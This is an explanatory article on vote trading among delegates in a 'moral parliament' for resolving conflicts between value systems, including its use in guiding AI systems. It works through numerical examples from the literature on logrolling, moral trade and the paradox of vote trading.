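# Vote trading among delegates for rival human value systems

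## What is a parliament of value delegates, and what counts as trading votes?

A value parliament is a procedure for making decisions on behalf of value systems that conflict. Each value system gets value delegates in proportion to its support or to the credence placed in it. Credence is degree of belief, so someone who thinks a moral theory is as likely to be true as false has 50% credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and whoever set up the parliament acts on the result. The delegates may be imaginary figures in one person's reasoning or computer programs that represent actual groups of people. Several researchers have proposed using such parliaments to direct artificial intelligence (AI) systems that have to serve people with different values.

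Delegates can bargain partly by trading votes. One delegate gives up its vote on an issue that matters little to it in exchange for another delegate's vote on an issue that matters more to it. Legislators have long done the same, and political scientists call the practice logrolling. Scholars have disputed since around 1960 whether it serves the whole assembly or only the traders. Casella and Macé (2020) surveyed the theory and related experiments in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and concluded that trading votes for votes improves on not trading only under strong and restrictive assumptions.

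### Seats, bargaining and the vote

The parliament began as a way for one person to decide what to do when they are unsure which moral theory is true and the theories give conflicting advice. In a short 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament, in numbers proportional to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with a colleague, Toby Ord, offered the model as a metaphor that seemed roughly right but left much open.

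The post's example gives 90% probability to moral egoism, the view that people should look after themselves, and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that they should bring about the greatest sum of happiness. The egoist delegates mostly get their way. But the utilitarian delegates can give way on every other issue in return for getting their way on the one they think most important, so the person gives part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise lives selfishly.

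Under majority rule, a bloc with 90% of the seats has no reason to bargain. Bostrom proposed to give it one by misleading the delegates. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a tenth of the votes is worth bargaining for. In fact, the parliament takes whichever option gets the most votes.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, specified more of the procedure. In the simplest case, there are a hundred seats, one for each percentage point of credence. Before a vote, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion. Newberry and Ord favour counting the votes by proportional chances voting, a rule that makes Bostrom's lottery explicit, though they regard the parliament as a family of procedures.

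Newberry and Ord's example is a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. Forty of her delegates hold that only human welfare counts, and they want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count vertebrates but not clams, and want the linguine. Ten count all animals and want the curry. Twenty hold that eating pork is forbidden and accept either of the other dishes. If Kira follows her most probable theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, with 50% behind it. Newberry and Ord judge that the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, since nobody strongly objects to it, while sixty delegates would bargain hard against the pie and ten against the clams. The example doesn't specify how much each delegate cares, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a derivation. The curry is also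 a compromise within one motion rather than a vote trade, which requires at least two decisions. Newberry and Ord say that when there are several decisions, delegates can use their bargaining power where they think the stakes are high.

That freedom is the main reason for having bargaining in the model. A rule that counts only which theories approve of an option ignores how strongly each theory favours or opposes it. The best-known alternative, maximising expected choiceworthiness, accounts for this by scoring each option on the strength of each theory's reasons for it, then picking the option with the highest average score, weighted by credence. But this requires putting the scores of rival theories on one scale, and a theory with almost no credence can dominate the result if it treats everything as astronomically important. In a parliament, as Newberry and Ord describe it, a theory's power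 comes only from its seats. Its delegates can concentrate that power on a few issues, but they cannot gain more by treating every issue as vital. Newberry and Ord admit that a full set of rules may be about as hard to find as the ideal form of government.

### From one person's doubt to many people's disagreement

Some work on AI keeps the one-person reading and treats the machine as the uncertain agent. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) draws on voting systems to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets the credences shift with the situation, so an initial lean towards utilitarianism can give way to duty-based ethics in a particular setting.

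An AI system that acts for a whole population has to deal with disagreement between people who may each be quite certain of their values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the central challenge for theorists is not to identify the true moral principles for AI. If that is right, seats in the parliament have to reflect the values people actually hold rather than the designers' own credences. Proposals sometimes mix the two. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated moral parliament that simulates stakeholders with different values, yet it assigns the delegates by how likely each theory is to be correct: 40% for utilitarianism, 30% for Kantianism and 30% for virtue ethics. There is no reason to expect the share of people who hold a view to match the probability that the view is true.

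Real systems fall at various points between imaginary delegates and actual representatives. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose a parliament of several AI delegates, each assigned a moral framework. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, work out the possible actions, simulate a negotiation, and treat the outcome as the moral answer. Nobody in that negotiation has appointed a representative. Users of *Habermolt* (2026), a platform already open to the public, have appointed AI agents that start from their views and deliberate for them when the users cannot take part.

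The difference matters because designers can stipulate so much about imaginary delegates. Newberry and Ord's delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place, though Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually realize this. They suggest that one could also stipulate that delegates have no incentive to misrepresent their preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical". There is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so the philosopher has to choose what each delegate would get in that case, which is called the disagreement point.

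With real people there usually is such a fact, and they also have real incentives to exaggerate. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, notes that voters who have to say how strongly they feel have reason to call every issue paramount. A community that loses a vote in an AI's parliament also has to live with the result, whether or not its beliefs are true, while a false theory in Kira's head is no worse off for losing.

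*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies to AI an old distinction between two kinds of representative: a delegate in the strict sense, who acts as the constituents would, and a trustee, who follows their own judgement. Vote trading complicates this distinction because the representative supports something its constituents oppose. A strict delegate can do that faithfully only if it knows not just its constituents' positions but also how much each issue matters to them and whether they would accept the trade.

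### One trade, with a third delegate looking on

Suppose an AI system manages a town's public funds, and three delegates with one vote each decide how to spend them. Nature represents people who put wildlife first, Heritage represents those who put inherited places and customs first, and Thrift represents those who think the money should stay with taxpayers. The delegates vote on two proposals, a wildlife reserve and the repair of an old chapel, and a simple majority decides each.

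| Delegate | If the reserve passes | If the chapel repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | +5 | −1 |
| Heritage | −1 | +5 |
| Thrift | −2 | −2 |

These numbers are stakes, meaning how much each delegate gains or loses, on its own scale, from the outcome of an issue. If a proposal fails, every delegate's gain or loss is 0.

Without a trade, both proposals fail by two votes to one. Now Nature gives Heritage its vote on the chapel in exchange for Heritage's vote on the reserve. This is a vote trade, and both proposals now pass by two to one. Nature gains 5 on the reserve and loses 1 on the chapel, for a net gain of 4, and Heritage also has a net gain of 4. Thrift loses 4 as a non-trader, a delegate who takes no part in the trade but is still affected by it.

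Both of the votes that changed hands were pivotal, meaning that each transfer changed the outcome of an issue. If Thrift had two more seats, the same exchange would achieve nothing, because both proposals would fail by three to two. Casella and Macé trace the general point to the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams, who argued in 1973 that if two members trade and each looks only at the immediate result, both can gain only if each hands over a pivotal vote. A vote is therefore unlike ordinary goods such as apples, because its value depends on who holds all the other votes, and using it changes a decision that binds everybody. The traders may not know whether a vote is pivotal. In Jones's model, members know nothing about their partner's preferences and have to weigh the chance that a trade will make no difference.

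Nature and Heritage could reach the same result by combining the reserve and the chapel into a package, a single vote in which both pass or both fail. Each would support the package because it brings a net gain of 4, and neither would have to trust the other to deliver a promised vote. Casella and Macé count packages as implicit vote trades, and the term "logrolling" covers both packages and exchanges of votes.

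Adding up a row of the table assumes that the delegates have separable preferences, meaning that a delegate's view of one issue does not depend on how the other turns out. That could easily be false. If the builders' road to the chapel ran through the proposed reserve, Nature would object to the repair much more once the reserve existed. Thrift might accept one new expense but not two. Much of the formal theory assumes separability anyway, as Casella and Macé do throughout their treatment of logrolling.

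### Better for everyone, or better in total

We cannot tell whether the trade was good by asking whether it was a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one delegate better off and none worse off. The trade was not one, because Thrift lost, but cancelling it would not be one either, because Nature and Heritage would lose. All four possible outcomes (neither project, either one alone, or both) are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change from any of them would be a Pareto improvement.

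Under the other standard, we add up the stakes, so the trade yields a net gain of 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. Jones measures group welfare this way because it compares the gains of a passionate minority directly with the losses of an indifferent majority. Early work by economists mostly used the Pareto standard, and Jones quotes one theorist, John Ferejohn, who thought that with any other notion of welfare, nobody could decide whether vote trading produces gains.

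Changing Thrift's two entries from −2 to −5 shows that Ferejohn had a point. Thrift votes as before and would make the same choices between any gambles over the four outcomes, and the other two make the same trade. But the total is now 4 + 4 − 10 = −2, so the trade is now a mistake. Whether the trade is a mistake therefore depends on the unit used for Thrift's losses, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume no privileged unit for comparing one moral theory with another.

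The trade did not require a common unit. The Nature delegation only had to know that the reserve mattered more to it than the chapel did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish such stakes, which compare issues within one theory, from stakes that compare theories with each other. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, count it as an advantage of bargaining that the parties need no exchange rate between their scales. An observer who wants to add up the results does need a common scale. If the observer also weights each delegation's stakes by its seats, the total is expected choiceworthiness, which the parliament was supposed to do without.

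The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reviews several ways philosophers have tried to supply a common scale. One is to look for something the theories share. If human welfare matters in two theories, and they differ only over whether beauty matters too, a unit of welfare can serve as the yardstick for both. This offers little help with theories that have less in common, such as utilitarianism and Kantianism. Another is to suppose that all moral theories place actions on a single universal scale. Critics reply that a theory's numbers may be just a convenient way of writing down its rankings, and it is hard to see what evidence could separate two theories with the same rankings but different scales. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote Edward Gracely, who held that moral systems are different ways of viewing reality and cannot be directly compared. Some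 theories may have no magnitudes to compare. Kantianism sorts acts into those that satisfy its basic principle and those that violate it, with no measure of how many times worse murder is than lying.

Ted Lockhart proposed a more mechanical method, which gives every theory an equal say by treating the distance between the best and worst available options as the same for each. In the town, Nature's outcomes run from −1 to +5, a range of 6, so its gain of 4 becomes two thirds, as does Heritage's. Thrift's loss of 4 is its whole range, so it counts as 1, and would still count as 1 if Thrift's entries were −5 instead of −2. The total is then a gain of one third, and the dispute over Thrift's unit seems settled.

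But if the agenda also includes a third proposal, worth 10 to Nature, 10 to Heritage and nothing to Thrift, Nature's and Heritage's ranges grow to 16. Their gains from the original trade shrink to a quarter each, and the trade now shows a net loss of one half, even though the reserve and the chapel are unchanged. The encyclopedia raises a closely related objection. Because Lockhart's rule treats each choice in isolation, it can weigh the same two theories differently from one choice to the next, and so can lead to a series of decisions that is worse by every theory's standards than another available series. A later method instead equalises the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options. This avoids dependence on the agenda, but there are infinitely many possible options, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each set of them.

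Comparing the delegates' stakes is no easier when they represent actual people. Someone still has to choose a number for Thrift's stake, and Thrift's supporters now have a motive to report a large one. Any total of stakes therefore depends on a choice of scale that some delegates could reasonably reject. That choice doesn't matter when every delegate ends up worse off by its own standards. Riker and Brams showed that a series of trades can have this result even when each trade benefits the pair who made it.

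## When does trading votes give every delegate a better deal?

Majority voting counts how many delegates support a proposal but not how much each of them cares. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock started from this defect when they made the classic case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962; the chapter is online at Econlib as *Simple Majority Voting*). Under majority rule, a voter who passionately opposes a measure has no more influence than one who mildly favours it. Both could be better off if the opponent could offer the supporter something for his vote, and in a legislature he can offer his own vote on another measure. The sociologist James Coleman supported Buchanan and Tullock's argument in 1966.

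Buchanan and Tullock imagined a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might win a national referendum with 51% of the vote, even if few of its supporters cared much. They thought it would have no chance in Congress, because the Southern Democrats' allies would offer their votes on other bills in exchange for votes against it. Voters in a referendum can't easily make such deals. Each has a tiny share of the vote and doesn't know when the next referendum will come, and because the ballot is secret, no one can check whether the others kept their promises.

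Trading changes the outcome of a vote only when the minority cares enough about the issue to give up votes on other issues that some members of the majority value more than winning on this one. If the majority cares at least as much as the minority, its members can match any offer and the result stays the same. As with the reserve and the chapel, nobody has to compare feelings on a common scale to make a trade.

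### Two theories and two choices

Trading is easiest to defend when there are only two parties. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense moral theory. She faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. The four possible outcomes have these values:

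| Outcome | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk, kill one | +10 | −10 |
| Reduce extinction risk, let two die | +9 | +9 |
| Help the homeless, kill one | −9 | −9 |
| Help the homeless, let two die | −10 | +10 |

If Jenny flips a coin for each choice, each outcome has a one in four chance. The utilitarian delegates can expect (10 + 9 − 9 − 10) / 4 = 0, and the common-sense delegates can also expect 0. If each side instead gives way on the issue that matters less to it, Jenny reduces extinction risk and lets the two die, and each side gets 9.

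Both sides gain from trading because their priorities differ. Winning on the donation is worth 19 points to the utilitarian side, and winning on the killing is worth only 1. For the common-sense side, these figures are reversed. Without a trade, each side has an even chance of winning each issue. Trading makes each side certain to win its major issue, an average gain of 9.5 points, and certain to lose its minor one, an average loss of half a point. If both sides cared mainly about the killing, there would be no such deal, because whichever side gave way on it would lose 9.5 points on average and gain only half a point on the donation.

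With only two parties, there is also no third party that a trade could harm. Any deal that both sides prefer to the coin flips is therefore a Pareto improvement, provided that Jenny considers the two choices together rather than one at a time.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach this compromise by applying the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, rather than by having delegates vote. The rule selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. To allow for unequal credences, each theory's gain is first raised to the power of that theory's credence. If the disagreement point is −10 for each side, the compromise gives gains of 19 and 19. Utilitarianism's favourite outcome gives gains of 20 and 0, so its product is zero.

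With these numbers, the compromise remains the best option under the Nash rule until one theory has more than 95% of the credence. Under majority voting, the utilitarian delegates would need only 51 of the 100 seats to take their 10 points without bargaining. Jenny's even split gives each side something to trade, because each has a real chance of winning each choice.

### Three delegates with a proposal each

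To see what changes with a third party, suppose that Thrift in the earlier town example now proposes a tax rebate, alongside Nature's wildlife reserve and Heritage's chapel repair. Each proposal is worth +5 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the other two delegates. The voting rules are the same.

| What passes | Nature | Heritage | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve and chapel repair | +3 | +3 | −4 |
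| All three proposals | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Without trading, every proposal fails by two votes to one and everyone gets 0. If all three pass, each delegate gains 5 from its own proposal and loses a total of 4 from the other two, so everyone ends up with +1, which is a Pareto improvement over passing nothing.

The delegates can pass all three proposals by trading votes in a circle. Nature gives Heritage its vote on the chapel, Heritage gives Thrift its vote on the rebate, and Thrift gives Nature its vote on the reserve. Each sponsor then has two votes for its own proposal. The delegates could also combine the three proposals into a package, which they would pass unanimously if the only alternative were to pass none of them.

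But Nature and Heritage can do better by leaving Thrift out. If they trade only with each other, the reserve and the chapel repair pass, the rebate fails, and the payoffs are (3, 3, −4). The total is +2, compared with +3 if all three proposals pass, but each of the two traders gets 3 rather than 1. So the delegates may not choose a deal that benefits everyone, even when one exists. Whether they do depends partly on who can trade with whom and partly on the voting rule.

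Whether trading helps everyone also depends on how much each delegate loses from the others' proposals. If that loss is *c* per proposal instead of 2, passing all three gives every delegate 5 − 2*c*, which is a gain only if *c* is less than 2.5. Two delegates who trade alone each get 5 − *c*, so they gain as long as *c* is less than 5. If *c* is between 2.5 and 5, each pair has a reason to trade, although passing all three proposals would hurt every delegate.

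Adding delegates lowers the limit. With five delegates, five proposals and the original loss of 2, passing everything would give each delegate a gain of 5 from their own proposal and a loss of 8 from the other four, for a net loss of 3. A loss that seems small for one proposal may therefore be too large if every delegate has a proposal to pass.

Buchanan and Tullock described a larger version of this problem. A hundred farmers in a township share the cost of repairing local roads, and each road serves only four or five of them. If the farmers vote on each repair separately, nearly all of them vote against paying for a road they don't use, and no road gets repaired. By trading votes, farmers on different roads can support one another's repairs and keep the roads usable.

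But each bargain needs only 51 votes, so the farmers who make it can ignore what it costs the other 49. Those 49 make their own bargains, often with some of the 51. The township ends up maintaining every road to a higher and more expensive standard than makes sense even for the farmers who live along it.

This example weakens Buchanan and Tullock's claim that, by the Pareto standard, almost any voting system that allows such exchanges would be better than one that gives all preferences equal weight on each issue. The claim is convincing if we consider only the passionate opponent and the indifferent supporter, but it doesn't follow for everyone else affected by the result.

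Vote trading can also benefit non-traders. In another of their examples, people in the eastern United States want water projects throughout the country, each group of Westerners cares only about projects in its own area, and Southerners are indifferent. If the Westerners trade votes to get their projects approved, the Easterners benefit without taking part. So to judge a trade, we have to know what the non-traders value as well as how many there are.

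### Why a constant loser has nothing to sell

After Nature and Heritage have traded, Thrift still needs one more vote to pass its rebate. It can offer its votes on the reserve and the chapel repair, but both proposals already pass without them. Nature and Heritage would gain nothing from these votes and would each lose 2 if the rebate passed, so Thrift stays at −4.

A transferred vote can change an issue's result only if it leaves the winning side. Moving a vote from the losing side to the winning side only widens the margin, and moving it between two delegates on the losing side leaves the count unchanged. Thrift is now on the losing side of all three issues, so none of its votes is pivotal.

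The same is true of any delegation that loses every issue. One that always loses by 51 to 49 has no more to trade than one that always loses by 95 to 5. Casella and Macé credit Coleman with an early version of Riker and Brams's point about pivotal votes, because he had noted that the value attached to a proposal must reflect who has power over it. He did not, however, measure that power by whether a vote is pivotal.

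Buchanan and Tullock's Southern Democrats could protect themselves only because other members of Congress needed their votes on other bills. If a fixed bloc of 51% had voted together on everything, it would have had no reason to trade with the remaining 49%. So vote trading can protect a minority that is outvoted on the issue it cares about most but belongs to narrow majorities on other issues. It doesn't help a minority that is outvoted on everything, which may need protection most.

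In a value parliament, a minority's ability to trade votes depends on whether the same groups oppose each other on every issue. Suppose the supporters of a small religion lose on the issue most important to them but side with different groups on taxes, parks and schools. Their delegates can often offer their votes on those issues in exchange for support on the one they care about most. If every issue instead divides the parliament into the same two camps, the smaller camp has nothing to offer because the larger camp can win every vote without it.

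*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) describes a related effect of political polarisation. As people's views on separate issues come to follow party lines, it gets harder to find an issue that matters to one side but not much to the other. Polarisation can therefore remove both the differences in priorities that make trades worthwhile and the shifting majorities that give minorities pivotal votes.

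### Moral trade

A group without useful votes may still have something else to offer, such as money or a change in its own behaviour. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) considers this wider range of exchanges. It defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, and treats deals between legislators as the best-known practical example. For instance, a senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for the policy they care about most.

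In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but giving up meat would be only a small sacrifice for him. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a fairly small sacrifice for something the other considers important, much as the two sides in Jenny's case concede the issues that matter less to them.

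Trade is possible even between direct opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so both would prefer to give the money to Oxfam, which they also support. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side's charity is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two original donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side. Giving the combined $2,000 to Oxfam is better by their own standards as long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's charity.

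Ord thinks the potential gains are large, since charities with opposing aims have budgets totalling billions of dollars a year. But he doubts that they could match those from ordinary trade, and he knows of no clear way to add up improvements measured by different moral views. The budgets also overstate the money available, because only donations that would cancel out can be redirected without loss, and the opponents have to agree on an alternative that they value enough.

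Trust also limits trading, because Paul and Victoria each have to believe that the other will keep the agreement and wouldn't have made the same change without it. Ord calls the second requirement counterfactual trust and considers it a serious obstacle, because even Paul can't be sure he would otherwise have kept eating meat.

Some evidence suggests that people would accept such deals. In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they and a political opponent each had $100 to donate, and whether they would agree to both give to a charity they supported instead. When the money would otherwise have gone to the Democrats and Republicans, 86.2% said they would agree. When it would have gone to groups on opposite sides of the abortion debate, 73% did. No real donations depended on the answers, and people with stronger views, who are the most likely to donate, were less willing. A short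 explanation of vote trading in Congress made people less open to the deal, though Pelc had expected the opposite.

The effects on people outside the trade are harder to judge. In the gun example, they may roughly balance because each campaign loses the same amount, but other trades may be less even. Ord accepts that moral trade can make things worse according to the views of non-traders, but thinks it very unlikely that the harms would exceed the benefits if people of all views took part. The township example gives a reason to doubt this. All the farmers can take part in bargains, yet they still spend too much on roads because each bargain leaves out some of the people who pay for it.

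### Goods that everyone values a little

Suppose that two value systems each control half of the available resources and value results in proportion to the resources spent on them. A trade can then at most double the value each gets, because at best all the resources, rather than half, serve its values almost perfectly. Jenny's compromise comes close to this limit, raising each theory from 10 points out of 20 under the coin flips to 19, measured from that theory's worst outcome.

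*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a way to far exceed this ceiling. Forethought calls something a "moral public good" if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In the paper's example, a million people in the far future each own a galaxy, which they can use to run simulations of themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all.

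If people act separately, each uses their own galaxy for simulations, which gives them a value of 1. If everyone agrees to create the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth one thousandth as much per galaxy, for a total of 1,000. With *N* people who each prefer their own projects by *r* to 1, the agreement multiplies the value each person gets by *N*/*r*, so it helps only if *N* is greater than *r*. With 500 people instead of a million, everyone would be worse off.

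This gain comes from a minor goal that the parties share, not from different priorities as in Jenny's case. The delegates therefore don't need to swap votes and can vote for a motion that requires everyone to contribute. They also don't have the same reason to leave anyone out that Nature and Heritage had to leave out Thrift, because each additional contributor makes the others better off.

The motion has to be binding, because each person would prefer to keep their own galaxy while everyone else contributes. A person who contributed alone would give up 1 to gain 0.001. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. A contract that requires everyone to sign will fail if one person refuses. If it requires only 90% to sign, people have a reason to hold out and let others contribute. Forethought prefers governments that can tax people to fund shared goods. A value parliament could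 do the same if it controlled everyone's resources, but not if it only advised the owners.

The thousandfold figure also depends on people valuing a million galaxies of the shared good a million times as much as one. People might instead spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goals whatever the price, which Forethought says is how they typically behave today. Coordination would then make the shared good cheaper for each person without leading anyone to spend more on it. If people have no moral goals in common, there is nothing for them to fund together.

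Even when everyone values some good, smaller groups may prefer something else. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as the universal good. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists is then worth ten times as much to the nationalist as cooperating with all 10 billion people. The other 9 billion would be non-traders, and the nationalists' projects might be worthless or even harmful to them.

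## How can trades that help the traders leave everyone worse off?

The farmers in Buchanan and Tullock's township had to pay for road bargains they took no part in. Economists call such a loss an external cost. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) gives an example in which external costs leave every member worse off than if nobody had traded, even though every member gets to trade and each trade benefits the two members who make it.

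Riker and Brams tried to reconcile two opinions of vote trading. Most scholars and citizens had condemned it as a kind of intrigue, and the dictionaries that Riker and Brams consulted gave only unflattering examples of "logrolling" in politics. Buchanan, Tullock and Coleman had replied that trading makes the traders better off. Riker and Brams accepted this, but added that the people outside a trade may lose more than the traders gain.

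### Three delegates and six proposals

The example has three voters, whose places Nature, Heritage and Thrift can take with a new set of stakes. There are six proposals, and the voting rules and scoring are the same as in the earlier examples. Casella and Macé give the stakes as follows:

| Delegate | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 |
| Heritage | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
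| Thrift | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 |

Nature, Heritage and Thrift each strongly support two proposals (+3 each), mildly support two (+2 each) and oppose two (−4 each). Two delegates support each proposal and one opposes it, so without trading all six pass by two votes to one. Each delegate then gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4 = 2.

Heritage and Thrift trade first. Heritage gives Thrift its vote on X, which Heritage mildly supports and Thrift opposes. In return, Thrift gives Heritage its vote on Y, which Thrift mildly supports and Heritage opposes. Both proposals now fail. Heritage gives up 2 on X but avoids a loss of 4 on Y, so it gains 2. Thrift likewise gains 2. Nature, which strongly supports both proposals, loses 6.

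Nature can't revive X, because it would need Thrift's vote and the most it could offer in return is to help defeat V. Thrift would gain 4 from the defeat of V but lose 4 from the return of X, so it would gain nothing overall. Nature can still trade with Heritage on other proposals. It votes against W in exchange for Heritage's vote against Z, and both proposals fail. Nature and Heritage gain 2 each, while Thrift, which strongly supported both proposals, loses 6.

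Nature and Thrift then make the last trade. Thrift gives up its vote on T, Nature gives up its vote on V, and these proposals fail too. Each trader gains 2 and Heritage loses 6.

| Trades made so far | Proposals that fail | Nature | Heritage | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Heritage with Thrift | X, Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Also Nature with Heritage | X, Y, W, Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
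| Also Nature with Thrift | All six | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each delegate gains 2 from each of the two trades it makes and loses 6 from the one trade it is left out of. Its net change is 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, so it falls from 2 to 0 on its own scale.

### When the same trades would help

The result does depend on how strongly each delegate opposes the proposals it dislikes. Let *a* be the loss to a proposal's opponent, *m* the gain to its mild supporter and *s* the gain to its strong supporter. A trader avoids *a* and gives up *m*, while the non-trader loses 2*s*. After all three trades, each delegate's payoff has changed by

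2(*a* − *m*) − 2*s* = 2(*a* − *m* − *s*).

The delegates want these trades whenever *a* is greater than *m*, but the trades leave them better off only if *a* is greater than *m* + *s*. With *m* = 2 and *s* = 3, any *a* between 2 and 5 produces the paradox. If *a* were 6, the delegates would start at −2 each, and the same three trades would bring them all to 0. Both traders would want to trade in either case, so their willingness is poor evidence that a trade is good for the parliament.

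The number of proposals also matters. In the earlier example, with one proposal per delegate, Thrift had nothing left to offer once Nature and Heritage had traded. Here each pair of delegates has two proposals of its own to trade on, so the delegate who loses from one trade still has useful votes to offer in another.

With only two proposals, pairwise trading can't produce the paradox, however many delegates there are. Casella and Palfrey (2015), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm*, proved that it always ends in a Pareto optimal outcome if preferences are separable. After a trade, one trader has got its way on one proposal and its partner on the other. Reversing either result alone would hurt the trader who wanted it, and reversing both would hurt both traders, so no change would suit everybody, even though the non-traders may have lost heavily.

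In the six-proposal example, cancelling any one trade would hurt the two delegates who made it. Cancelling two trades would hurt the delegate who took part in both. Only cancelling all three makes everyone better off. The paradox therefore arises only when the harm to non-traders accumulates across several trades and each delegate is the non-trader in at least one of them.

### Why both traders have to give up a pivotal vote

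Every vote that changed hands in these trades was pivotal, as Riker and Brams's rule requires when delegates look only at the immediate result.

Both delegates can gain from a trade only if both traded votes are pivotal. Consider the case where Nature trades its vote on W for Heritage's vote on Z. If Nature's vote on W is not pivotal, the result on W stays the same, so any gain has to come from Z. If the result on Z also stays the same, neither delegate gains. If it changes, it does so because Nature casts the vote differently from how Heritage would have. Heritage must therefore have preferred the old result, so it loses from the trade. The same argument applies if Heritage's vote on Z is not pivotal.

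If delegates exchange several votes at once, each side must give up votes that change at least one result. The proof assumes separable preferences, majority rule, and delegates who know how the others will vote. A delegate who was uncertain might want a spare vote as insurance. If a lottery weighted by votes decided each proposal, every vote would change the odds and so have some value.

The proof also helps to explain how a trade harms delegates outside it. Two traders always disagree about the proposals whose results they change. If there are three delegates and X passes by two votes to one, one trader supports X and the other opposes it, so the second supporter must be the non-trader. The same is true of Y. A trade that overturns two majority decisions in a parliament of three therefore always defeats the non-trader on both.

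In a larger parliament, some non-traders gain. Suppose a proposal passes by 51 votes to 50, and one trader supports it while the other opposes it. If the trade defeats the proposal, the 50 other supporters lose and the 49 other opponents gain. With a one-vote margin, the losing non-traders outnumber the winning ones by one whatever the parliament's size, but the trade can still help non-traders overall if the 49 care much more about the proposal than the 50 do. As the parliament grows, the headcount therefore matters less and the distribution of stakes matters more.

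### Why refusing to trade doesn't help

Suppose Nature foresees where the trading will lead and decides to take no part. Heritage and Thrift still make their trade on X and Y, which puts Nature at −4. They can then make another trade, which Casella and Macé mention as an alternative to the sequence above. Thrift gives Heritage its vote on W in exchange for Heritage's vote on V. Each gives up 3 to avoid a loss of 4, so each gains 1. Heritage and Thrift finish with 5 each, while Nature loses another 4 and finishes with −8.

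Nature has the worst possible result, because all four proposals it supports have failed and both it opposes have passed. Since it is on the losing side of every vote, it couldn't trade now even if it changed its mind. Heritage or Thrift would also end up at −8 if either were the only one to refuse to trade.

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if neither had. In the parliament, trading corresponds to confessing. Nature gets 2 if nobody trades, 0 if it joins in as described, and −8 if it stands aside while the other two make every trade they can.

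Unlike a prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma, who can confess alone, a delegate needs a partner to trade votes. A single delegate therefore can't start the trading or stop the other two from trading with each other.

An agreement not to trade would have to include all three delegates and bind every pair. If only Nature and Heritage promised not to trade with each other, each could still trade with Thrift. If all three made the promise without a way to enforce it, any two could break it and go from 2 points each to 5. To prevent this, transferring votes would have to be impossible without the third delegate's consent, or carry a penalty large enough to cancel each trader's gain of 3 points.

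A package of all six proposals would give each delegate 2, but Heritage and Thrift, who together have a majority, would both prefer a package without X and Y. The full package is safe only if the rules prevent them from proposing the smaller one. Meeting afterwards to return all the traded votes would also help everyone, but the delegates would then have the same reasons to trade as before.

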